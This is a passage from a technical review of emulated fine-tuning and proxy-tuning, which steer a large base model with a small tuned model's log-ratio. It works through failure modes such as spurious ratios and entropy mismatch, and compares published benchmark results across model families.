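If the target's writing is on average 0.1 nats per token less probable under the source base than under the target, the divergence reaches 20 nats after only 200 tokens. The comparison with learned ratio estimators is only an analogy, because a source pair computes each probability explicitly instead of learning the ratio from samples, and the two small models are usually close to each other. The wide gap is between the text they learned from and the text they have to score. Extrapolation is still a danger. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports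 large errors from neural estimators in regions with little data, and notes that the true ratio becomes extremely large as two bell curves move apart. Newer estimators have not made the problem trivial, and *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) still uses distant bell curves to test accuracy.

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on prefix-level mismatch. *O²PD* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, that alone solved 73.8% and 85.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. When the larger model continued solutions begun by the smaller one, its accuracy fell, and longer beginnings lowered it further. When the smaller model continued the larger one's solutions, its accuracy rose. The second result is mildly encouraging for transfer to a larger target, where small models are also given a stronger model's text.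 But a good beginning also contains part of the solution, and a model can continue a text well even when its log-ratio against its own base is poor.

Bad prefixes cause a different problem. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), when a prefix contains wrong reasoning, a scoring model can split its probability between two modes, one of which begins a correction. In a repetition loop, the scoring model tends to predict more repetition and gives no useful signal. If both models in a source pair give the next repetition high probability, their log-ratio is close to zero and can't steer the target model out of the loop.

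Feng and colleagues warn that the log-ratio can be large and untrustworthy on text to which both small models give low probability, and they suspect that this gets worse late in long responses. But their own transfers worked without close agreement between the target and the small tuned model. They measured top-k overlap, the share of the target's k most probable tokens that are also among the small tuned model's k most probable. With a source pair from the R1-Distill family, overlap stayed lower for Qwen3 targets than for an R1-Distill target, but the Qwen3 targets still improved. Their explanation is that the log-ratio only has to rank tokens that are already likely under the target. A token outside the small model's top k can also have enough probability for a usable estimate, so low overlap is weaker evidence of an unreliable log-ratio than near-zero probability would be.

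### Filtering out the unreliable ratios

The earliest repair comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which predates emulated fine-tuning. The method generates text by searching for tokens with the highest ratio between a large model's probability and a small model's. It involves no fine-tuning and aims to avoid faults such as repetition, which are more common in small models. In one of the paper's examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. It made no sense in the sentence, but its ratio of about 37,500 was higher than that of any sensible continuation.

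Their plausibility constraint keeps a token only if

large model's probability ≥ α × probability of the large model's top token

with α = 0.1, and applies the ratio only to the tokens that remain. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint from a test with two GPT-2 models, the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

This collapse happened within a single model family, so extreme ratios among improbable tokens don't require different pretraining text. EFT has some protection that contrastive decoding lacks. Its output is t_S × (b_T/b_S), where b_T/b_S is the same kind of large-to-small ratio, but multiplying by t_S keeps the probability of a token like "NetMessage" low as long as the small tuned model gives it almost none. The protection fails when the ratio is large enough to make up for a tiny t_S, as in the 1%-to-50% example.

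The plausibility constraint helps only sometimes in that example. If the target's top token has 30%, the cutoff is 3% and the constraint removes the spurious token. If the top token has only 8%, the cutoff is 0.8% and the spurious token stays. In the reverse example, the right name has 60%, so the cutoff is 6%. If every alternative is below 6%, the name is the only candidate left and is chosen whatever its ratio. If one alternative has 30%, the name still ends up with about 2%. Feng and colleagues apply a related filter in training, using the log-ratio only on the target's k most probable tokens. The search by Zhou and colleagues likewise considers only text the target has written.

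Mitchell and colleagues instead tried a filter based on the small tuned model, because they were concerned that b_T/b_S could become extremely large for improbable and possibly poorly modelled tokens. At each prefix, they took the small tuned model's top-p set, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Inside the set they used EFT as usual. Outside it they set b_T/b_S to 1, so those tokens kept the small tuned model's probabilities before renormalising. They tested the filter on Llama-2 models, using GPT-4 to count factual errors and rate helpfulness.

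| Top-p set | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as a mild improvement in factuality and helpfulness. Factuality improved only at p = 0.95, where errors fell by about 4%. At the two stricter settings, errors rose by 16% to 17%. These differences may be due to chance. On one of the paper's 256-prompt sets, the four results would correspond to roughly 77, 74, 90 and 89 errors. If errors occur independently, a count of that size varies by about nine from run to run. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. In a separate check, it and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any error, although GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements.

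The untruncated result is more informative than the differences. If a spurious token took half the probability at one position in a hundred, a response of a few hundred tokens would usually contain at least one word that didn't belong, and truncation should have clearly raised helpfulness. So the fault must be uncommon or mild between these Llama-2 models. That fits the formula above, since two base models that one developer pretrained and released together should seldom differ by a factor of thousands in the probability they give a token with a real chance of appearing. Such differences should be more frequent between base models with different pretraining text, but the test included no such pair, so it gives little evidence about them.

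The choice of fallback may matter too. Outside the top-p set, this rule discards the target base's probability along with the unreliable ratio. Setting t_S/b_S to 1 there would instead fall back on the target base. The table applies both rules to the two worked examples, assuming that every other token is inside the top-p set and has a ratio of 1. It also includes two ways of limiting the ratio. One is the relative density-ratio from *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021), which for a source pair is t_S / (α × t_S + (1 − α) × b_S) and cannot exceed 1/α. The other is a floor on negative log-ratios, log λ / (1 − λ), from *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026). Both α and λ are 0.1.

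| Rule | Spurious token (target base: 1%) | Right name (target base: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EFT | 50% | 1.5% |
| b_T/b_S set to 1 (Mitchell and colleagues) | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| t_S/b_S set to 1 | 1% | 60% |
| Relative density-ratio | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Floor on the log-ratio | 50% | 10% |

The rule that Mitchell and colleagues tested removes the spurious token but makes the loss of the right name worse. This could explain why stricter truncation didn't reduce factual errors, since the large base is there mainly to supply facts that the small model lacks. The relative density-ratio limits boosts but not suppression, and the floor does the reverse. Ko and colleagues had good reason to worry about suppression, because early in ordinary on-policy distillation, the most negative 1% of teacher-to-student log-ratios accounted for over 95% of their estimate of the squared size of the updates.

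Limiting the ratio also removes real changes. In the previous section's example of a polite reply, the transfer should carry over the factor of 5,000 on the opening word, but a cap of 10 would remove most of it. The tuned model's probabilities distinguish this change from the spurious factor of 100 in a way that the size of the ratio can't, since the model gives the polite word 50% and the spurious token 0.01%. Falling back on the target base only where both small models give almost no probability would keep the polite word's boost and correct both worked examples. It would still miss a confident error after an unfamiliar prefix.

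## What goes wrong when two base models spread their probability differently?

Two base models can give reliable probabilities to the same tokens, and even rank them in the same order, yet differ in how strongly they favour the top ones. A sharp model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, while a diffuse model spreads it more evenly. Entropy measures this spread as the average of −log probability over tokens drawn from the model. It is zero when one token has all the probability. A 90% to 10% split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a 75% to 25% split has 0.56 nats.

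A simple way to describe such a pair of bases is to make one a power of the other:

b_S ∝ b_T^s

If s is below 1, the source base is the more diffuse of the two. If s is above 1, it is the sharper. When fine-tuning purely reweights the base, this does no harm at a single token, because b_S cancels out of the log-ratio. Under replacement, t_S equals the fixed distribution p*, and the EFT formula gives

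output ∝ p* × b_T / b_S ∝ p* × b_T^(1 − s)

Direct tuning would give p* alone, so the second factor is the error.

### A correction of the wrong size

Suppose the target base is b_T = (0.9, 0.1) and s is 0.5. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.949 and 0.316, which normalise to give the source base b_S = (0.75, 0.25). The demonstrations use both tokens equally, so p* = (0.5, 0.5). The source pair's ratios are then 0.67 and 2, and multiplying the target's probabilities by them gives weights of 0.6 and 0.2, or (0.75, 0.25) after renormalising. Fine-tuning had to remove only a 3-to-1 preference from the source base, so the log-ratio corrects only that much. The target base starts with a 9-to-1 preference, so after the correction it still favours the first token 3 to 1.

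If the small base is sharper, the correction is too large. With s = 1.5, b_S is (0.964, 0.036), a 27-to-1 preference. Dividing the target's odds by 27 turns 9 to 1 into 1 to 3, so the output is (0.25, 0.75). This makes the target's less likely token the more likely one, although the demonstrations favour neither token.

The second error, which occurs when s is above 1, is probably more harmful, because the more probability the target base gives a token, the more the formula lowers that token's probability relative to p*. When s is below 1, the extra factor is a weakened copy of the target base's preferences. This reduces variety where the demonstrations deliberately use several phrasings, but it can help where the target base has learned a fact that the small tuned model hasn't.

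The output alone isn't enough to tell whether there is an error. If the correct effect of the fine-tuning reward is to divide the odds by 3 on any base model, then direct tuning would also produce (0.75, 0.25) in the first example.

### Why some base models are sharper than others

Model size is the most predictable cause of a difference in spread. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a language model's average entropy equals its training loss once training has converged. At a minimum of the loss, multiplying all the logits by a number slightly different from 1 can't change the loss to first order. This means the average logit of the tokens in the data equals the average logit of tokens drawn from the model, so the loss equals the entropy. Measurements on the OLMo 2 and Pythia families agreed closely with this result. Larger models reach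 a lower loss, so they also have lower entropy. Within a family trained on the same text, the small source base should therefore usually spread its probability more widely than the larger base.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports figures that suggest how large the gap can be. Lu and Liu pretrained models of four sizes on educational web text, without repeating any text within a run. After 50 billion tokens, the loss on held-out text was 0.50 nats per token higher for a 0.7-billion-parameter model than for an 8-billion-parameter one. If entropy follows loss, that is about twice the entropy gap in the first example above. The amount of training mattered as much as size. The larger model's loss fell by 0.63 nats between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, and the smaller model trained on 300 billion tokens slightly outperformed the larger one trained on 10 billion. A small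 base trained for long enough can therefore be as sharp as a large base with little training. But these figures are averages, and a better model also moves probability to different tokens, a change that raising the old distribution to a power cannot describe.

Repeating the training text many times keeps sharpening a model on that text, while its accuracy on other text improves only at first. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used an artificial source whose entropy they could calculate, and training loss fell far below that entropy in every run. Neither experiment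 measured the models' own entropy, but Zucchet and Linderman's result implies that it should fall with the training loss. The datasets were tiny compared with those used in commercial pretraining, so the effect on a released base model is likely to be smaller and limited to the data its developers repeated most.

Distillation during pretraining can make a base model's distribution sharper or flatter. Developers often train small base models partly to match a larger model's probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman prove that if training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), the student's average entropy at convergence exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. Minimising KL(student ‖ teacher) tends to have the opposite effect. When they distilled instruction-tuned Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the first objective raised the student's entropy and the second lowered it, whichever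 teacher they used. Training on text the teacher generated can also sharpen the student. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that students trained on one sampled answer per question tend to have narrower distributions than their teachers.

Some developers also add instructions and answers before they release a base model, often in a late phase called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tests such a mixture, but to study later fine-tuning rather than entropy. The added data probably sharpens the base model's distribution, since fine-tuning on instructions lowered the entropy of OLMo 2 models on both the instruction data and the original pretraining data. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, likewise found that instruction tuning reduced entropy in the Llama and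 Qwen2.5 families. They speculate that midtraining explains why newer base models differ from older ones in how their calibration improves with size, but the developers of three of the four families they studied have not published their training details.

Models labeled as base models can spread their probability very differently. On multiple-choice questions about cause and effect, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured entropies of 1.3 to 1.35 nats for Pythia and GPT-J models, close to the four-option maximum of 1.39, but only 0.29 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but the models' training data also differ, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

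Good calibration would not remove the mismatch. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were usually well calibrated when they answered without writing out reasoning first. A calibrated model that is right less often must spread its probability more widely, so a small base model and a large one can both be calibrated and still need corrections of different sizes.

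Measurements of entropy over whole outputs disagree. Cao and colleagues found that entropy per token rises as base models write longer passages, until it is well above their loss on human text. This excess roughly halved with every tenfold increase in model size on code, but hardly shrank on ordinary prose. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, instead found that outputs from OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo were less varied than their training data. They compared samples of complete outputs, whereas Cao and colleagues averaged next-token uncertainty. EFT combines next-token probabilities at a shared prefix, so the token-level measure is the relevant one.

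### The unknown strength of the log-ratio

Even two equally sharp bases leave open how strongly to apply the log-ratio, because its scale depends on the source model's unknown β. Suppose two developers tune the same base with the same reward, and response A earns 0.22 more than response B. With β = 0.1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 9. With β = 0.2, they rise by a factor of 3. Both log-ratios are correct, so users have to set the strength themselves, by multiplying the log-ratio by a coefficient α:

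output ∝ b_T × (t_S / b_S)^α

Under reweighting, this is the same as tuning the target model with a penalty of β/α. Setting α to 1 leaves the penalty at β, the strength a developer chose for a different model.

The length of fine-tuning can also affect the size of the log-ratio. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that as Olmo3-7B made more passes over its fine-tuning data, it became more confident in predictions that diverged from validation data, even as its accuracy on reasoning tests improved. Two models tuned on the same examples for different numbers of passes could therefore have log-ratios of quite different sizes, and a coefficient that works for one source pair may not work for another. Methods that train the target on the log-ratio also have to choose a coefficient of this kind.

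### Why one coefficient is not enough

A coefficient can cancel a difference in sharpness in special cases. With b_S ∝ b_T^s and replacement, the output becomes

output ∝ p*^α × b_T^(1 − αs)

Setting α = 1/s removes b_T, but it also raises p* to the power 1/s. In the first example, α = 2 gives the right answer only because the demonstrations are evenly split and squaring equal probabilities leaves them equal. The table uses the same b_T = (0.9, 0.1) and b_S = (0.75, 0.25) with different demonstrations. The first three columns give the probability of the first token.

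| Demonstrations (p*) | Output with α = 1 | Output with α = 2 | α that would give p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | −2.82 |

In the third row, the small base model already matches the demonstrations, so its log-ratio is zero and multiplying it has no effect. In the last row, the correction has the wrong sign, because tuning raises the token's probability from 75% to 80% in the small model, while tuning the target directly would lower it from 90% to 80%.

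These rows could be four prefixes in one response, and the difference in sharpness would vary between them too. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that with long contexts, some next tokens become almost perfectly predictable while others remain uncertain. Training can widen that contrast. According to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), repeated passes mainly reinforce the predictable tokens, while performance on the uncertain ones gets worse. A coefficient that is right on average may therefore be wrong at nearly every position where the next token is uncertain.

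With more than two tokens, a single coefficient may fail to balance them all correctly, even at one prefix. In the earlier replacement example, b_S = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), b_T = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and p* = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The right balance between tokens 2 and 3 requires α = 3.24, but between tokens 1 and 3 it requires α = −0.61.

### Choosing a new coefficient at every token

Fan, Lu and colleagues, in *On Giant’s Shoulders*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2024, let α change at each decoding step. They assume that fine-tuning would move the large model as far as it moved the small one at the same prefix, with KL divergence as the measure of distance. At every token, their program tries values of α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that minimises

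[KL(output ‖ b_T) − KL(t_S ‖ b_S)]² + [KL(b_T ‖ output) − KL(b_S ‖ t_S)]²

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the two terms measure the distance in both directions. The search requires no training or extra model runs, because the three sets of logits are the same for every α.

They tested the method on Llama-2-13B with source pairs of 1.1 billion parameters (TinyLlama) and 7 billion (Llama-2-7B). For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the tuned source models were existing chat models. The researchers fine-tuned the small bases on task examples for the other tasks, which were school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) and exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU). The fixed coefficient is α = 1, as in proxy-tuning. The last column is the mean of the five task scores. For the 1.1B pair, the paper's printed means of 31.7 and 34.9 don't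 match its own scores.

| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Summaries | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.9 | 46.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 29.9 |
| 1.1B pair, fixed α | 16.9 | 31.5 | 48.7 | 13.2 | 39.9 | 30.0 |
| 1.1B pair, changing α | 18.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 14.5 | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| 7B pair, fixed α | 37.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 14.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 |
| 7B pair, changing α | 39.3 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 15.3 | 57.2 | 46.1 |
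| Directly tuned | 47.2 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 15.5 | 57.9 | 47.8 |

The changing coefficient did better on every task, and it also beat fixed values of 0.5 and 1.5. It added little time. With the 7B pair, 1,000 examples took 166 seconds instead of 158, while the 13B model alone took 60. Measured from the untuned model's average, the method closed about 90% of the performance gap with the 7B pair, compared with 81% for the fixed coefficient. The paper's higher figure of 96.4% is the ratio of the two average scores. With the 1.1B pair, the method closed about 25% of the gap, and the fixed coefficient only about 1%.

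The 1.1B results also show a weakness in the selection rule. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the untuned model scored higher than either transfer, so α = 0 at every token would have been better. The rule can't account for this because it makes the large model move as far as the small one did, whether or not that helps.

Differences in sharpness undermine the equal-distance assumption. In the first example, tuning moves the small model 0.14 nats from its base (KL(t_S ‖ b_S)), while direct tuning would move the target 0.51 nats. The search selects α = 1.2, which lowers the favourite token from 75% to 71%, when the correct value is 50%. When the small base is the sharper one, the search selects α = 0.9, which raises the token from 25% to 32%. These changes remove only about a sixth and a quarter of the error, respectively. If tuning had reweighted the base instead, α = 1 would have been exact in both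 cases, and the search would have introduced an error.

A coefficient for each token can therefore correct part of the error in an adjustment's size at one prefix. It can't change the relative sizes of the log-ratios for different tokens there, and because it ranges from 0 to 2, it can't reverse an adjustment that points the wrong way. The method also doesn't determine the unknown β, because a source model that moved further under a weaker penalty makes the target move further too.

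## What do decoding experiments show within and across model families?

In a decoding experiment, researchers apply the log-ratio while the target base model generates text, without changing its weights, and then score the answers on ordinary tests. The scores show how much of the benefit of fine-tuning carries over, but they don't measure the distance in nats between EFT and direct tuning.

How well EFT appears to work depends heavily on the baseline. EFT almost always beats the untuned target base model, because that model often continues the prompt instead of answering it. The small tuned model is a harder baseline because anyone who can run EFT already has it and could use it alone with much less computation. Tuning the target model directly gives the result that EFT is meant to reach.

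### Results within one family

In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues tested EFT on three model families. The models in each source pair had about 7 billion parameters each. The target was the largest base model in each family, with 65 billion parameters for Llama-1, 70 billion for Llama-2 and 180 billion for Falcon. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged factuality and helpfulness, as in the truncation test.

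EFT scored nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over the families and both sets of prompts, on a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. Helpfulness improved less. The reverse combination, in which a large source pair steers a small base, mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the idea that the target supplies the facts and the source pair supplies the behaviour. However, the Llama-1 part of the average may overstate EFT's gains, because nobody had released a Vicuna model as large as the 65B target, and the large tuned model used for comparison had only 33 billion parameters.

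Mitchell and colleagues also tested a case closer to pure reweighting. They trained two copies of Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimization, one to be helpful and one to be harmless, and mixed the two log-ratios in varying proportions. The mixtures gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harm when applied to the 70B base than to the 7B base. The experiment didn't include a directly tuned 70B model, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain the transfer achieved.

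Mitchell and colleagues also found that, within Llama-2, the EFT output is close to the small tuned model's own distribution at most positions and differs sharply at only a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, the large changes fell on a digit of the calorie count and on one word near it. Since the EFT output is t_S × b_T/b_S, the two Llama-2 bases must usually give similar probabilities to the tokens that the tuned model is likely to write, which helps to explain why EFT works well within this family. Mitchell and colleagues used this closeness to speed up decoding. The small tuned model proposes a block of tokens, the other models check the block in one pass, and the program keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch. With blocks of eight tokens, this more than doubled the speed, from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, without changing the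 output.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and its base model to steer the 13B and 70B base models on standard benchmarks. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, and ToxiGen measures how often the model continues a list of hateful statements with another hateful statement. The table gives the results for the 70B target, in percent. Lower is better only in the last column.

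| Llama-2 model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 67.4 |
| 7B, tuned | 82.5 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 79.6 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 91% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned target at 13B and 88% at 70B, averaged over the five scores. The 7B chat model alone closes about 87% and 76% of the same gaps. The 70% for EFT is measured from the small tuned model, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. Measured from the 7B chat model, proxy-tuning the 70B base closes 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

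On written TruthfulQA answers, proxy-tuning did better than direct tuning. At 70B, 92.3% of its answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge from pretraining, while tuning at decoding time preserves it. If so, matching direct tuning exactly isn't always desirable. When they raised the coefficient on the log-ratio from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell because stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often.

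In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a single task, using either 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA or 7,500 worked solutions from GSM8K, and transferred the result.

| Llama-2 model | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B, directly tuned | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 63.1 | 67.9 |

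On trivia, the proxy-tuned 70B model nearly matched direct tuning. On mathematics it fell 14 points short, closing only about half the gap between the 7B model and the directly tuned 70B model. Both source models had supervised training, so both are probably closer to replacement than to reweighting. But a trivia answer is only a few tokens long, and getting it right depends mostly on facts the larger base model has learned. A mathematical solution takes many steps, so errors in the token probabilities have more chances to accumulate, and the log-ratio may also favour steps that suited the 7B model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

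The same models show that very large ratios can be correct. The GSM8K solutions mark the final answer with four hash symbols, a format the large base models would rarely produce on their own, yet over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions used it. Capping the log-ratio could prevent this change.

### Why a code expert is a hard case

For programming, Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python as the tuned source model and Llama-2-7B as the source base. The developers of CodeLlama-7B-Python trained Llama-2-7B further on general code and then specialised it in Python. In CodexEval, the model writes a Python function that fits a description, while DS-1000 contains Python problems from Stack Overflow. The scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts at a problem is correct.

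| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code expert | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B, untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B, directly tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B, untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning improved both targets on both tests, but it beat the 7B code expert in only one of the four comparisons, by less than two points. On DS-1000, even the proxy-tuned 70B target scored 50.6, three points below the expert.

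Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale doesn't help once a small model has specialised in a domain. A larger model is still much better at code when it is tuned on code directly, as the 70B model's 89.2 on CodexEval shows, so only the difference between two general-purpose bases fails to help.

Continued pretraining applies the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning to far more text, so it is a strong case of replacement. The factor b_T/b_S in the EFT output then compares two models that are both weaker at code than t_S. The untuned 70B base scored 43.9 on DS-1000 against the expert's 53.6, so the tokens it favors are often worse than the expert's.

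Suppose a program could call either a current function or an outdated one. The code expert gives the current function 60%, the small base gives it 20%, and the large base gives it 10% because it more strongly favors the usage common in its general training text. The expert-to-small-base ratios are 3 for the current function and 0.5 for the outdated one. Multiplying them by the large base's probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.45, so EFT produces the current function only 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the expert alone. This drop can occur even if both bases learned from the same text.

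The longer the small model trains on code, the further its probabilities move from those of its base, and a large ratio magnifies any disagreement between the two bases. The log-ratio also contains only what a 7B model could learn from the code. A 70B model would learn more from the same text, and reweighting by the small pair cannot supply the difference. Developers also use continued pretraining to adapt models to medicine, scientific writing and languages other than English, and these uses may have the same problem.

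### Comparison with methods that need no log-ratio

Proxy-tuning scores are more informative when compared with those of a method that combines the same models without a ratio. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) makes two such comparisons. One is with a method that averages the probabilities of the large base model and the small tuned model. The other is with the paper's own method, Nudging, in which the large base model generates text until its confidence drops, and the small tuned model then supplies one word.

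Nudging relies on the observation that base models are usually uncertain where tuned models disagree with them. Fei and colleagues had tuned models answer questions and counted a disagreement whenever the tuned model's preferred token was outside the corresponding base model's top three. In their main example, the base's top probability was below 50% at only 11% of all positions, but these positions included over 80% of the disagreements. Small and large tuned models also tended to choose similar tokens at these positions, often words that set the format or open a new step, such as "Here" or "1.".

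The large base model generates tokens until the probability of its most likely next token drops below a cutoff of 30% or 40%. The small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the large base continues from there. Fei and colleagues take a whole word from the small model because the base can complete a fragment wrongly. When the small model supplied only "Sure", a Llama-2 base tended to complete it as "Surely", and the answer usually got worse. In most tests, the small model supplied only about a tenth of the final tokens.

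The comparison covered 11 tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, with up to 200 questions from each. The paired model sizes were 7B and 70B for Llama-2, 2B and 27B for Gemma-2, and 1B and 7B for OLMo. The table gives average scores. The first two rows and the last row use larger samples of the same tests, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.

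| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small model, tuned | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Averaging | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |
| Large model, directly tuned | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

Proxy-tuning beat the small tuned model in all three families, but Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points. Even plain averaging beat proxy-tuning on Gemma-2. The 0.6-point difference on OLMo is too small to be meaningful because each average has a standard error of about one point. Proxy-tuning closed roughly three quarters of the gap between the small tuned model and direct tuning on Llama-2, but less than a third on Gemma-2, whose models were not all pretrained the same way.

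On Gemma-2, proxy-tuning's whole deficit against averaging comes from three tests. Proxy-tuning scored 25.3 against 49.3 on joining the last letters of several words, 51.0 against 65.5 on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and 51.5 against 65.0 on judging whether statements about sports are plausible. On the mathematics tests, it matched or slightly beat averaging and slightly beat Nudging. The log-ratio may therefore have been sound for some kinds of answer and poor for others within the same pair of models.

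To limit computation, Fei and colleagues ran a restricted version of proxy-tuning that fetched only the 100 most probable tokens from each model and kept those in all three lists. This should remove most of the extreme ratios among improbable tokens, so they probably don't explain the Gemma-2 result. But it can also remove a token that fine-tuning favours and to which the large base assigns very little probability, as with the four hash symbols. The comparison may therefore understate what full proxy-tuning can do. Fei and colleagues also report Nudging at cutoffs they chose for the best results, although it worked about equally well at any cutoff from 20% to 50%.

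Nudging can fail in a similar way to the code expert. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudged the Llama-3-70B base, the combination did worse on many tests than the 8B model alone. Fei and colleagues point out that Llama-3's developers used fine-tuning to strengthen abilities such as mathematics as well as to teach the answer format. On the MATH benchmark, the tuned 8B model scored 51.9 without examples, while the 70B base scored 41.4 even with examples in its prompt. Any method that hands generation back to an untuned base has this problem when fine-tuning has made the small model better at the task than the large base.

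Nudging passes words between models, not probabilities, so it also works when their vocabularies differ. Fei and colleagues used tuned models from two other families to nudge Gemma-2-27B.

| Tuned model that nudges Gemma-2-27B | GSM8K, tuned model alone | GSM8K, combined | MMLU, tuned model alone | MMLU, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
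| Gemma-2-2B-it (same family) | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

Gemma-2-27B alone scored 6.7 on GSM8K and 17.7 on MMLU, mostly because it didn't follow the instructions. With Nudging from Llama-2-7B-chat, it beat the directly tuned Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 48.5 and 57.4. So a small model from another developer can make a stronger base useful, and on MMLU it helped as much as a tuned model from the base's own family. This is encouraging for reusing old fine-tuning on new bases, but it isn't evidence about the log-ratio, because Nudging never computes one.

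### Direct tests across families

Few researchers have applied the token-level formula to a target from another family. One reason is that the formula needs a shared vocabulary, and developers usually build a new one for each family. Source pairs within a family are also easy to find, and they come with a directly tuned large model to compare against.

Liu and colleagues avoided the vocabulary problem in their multiple-choice test on GPT-3.5. They wanted to update the model, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and tested it on 3,531 questions from news quizzes published between June 2022 and December 2023. To make the tuned source model, they retrieved ten articles for each question and continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on them, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the log-ratio to GPT-3.5 then raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically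 significant, and it is notable because both Llama models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

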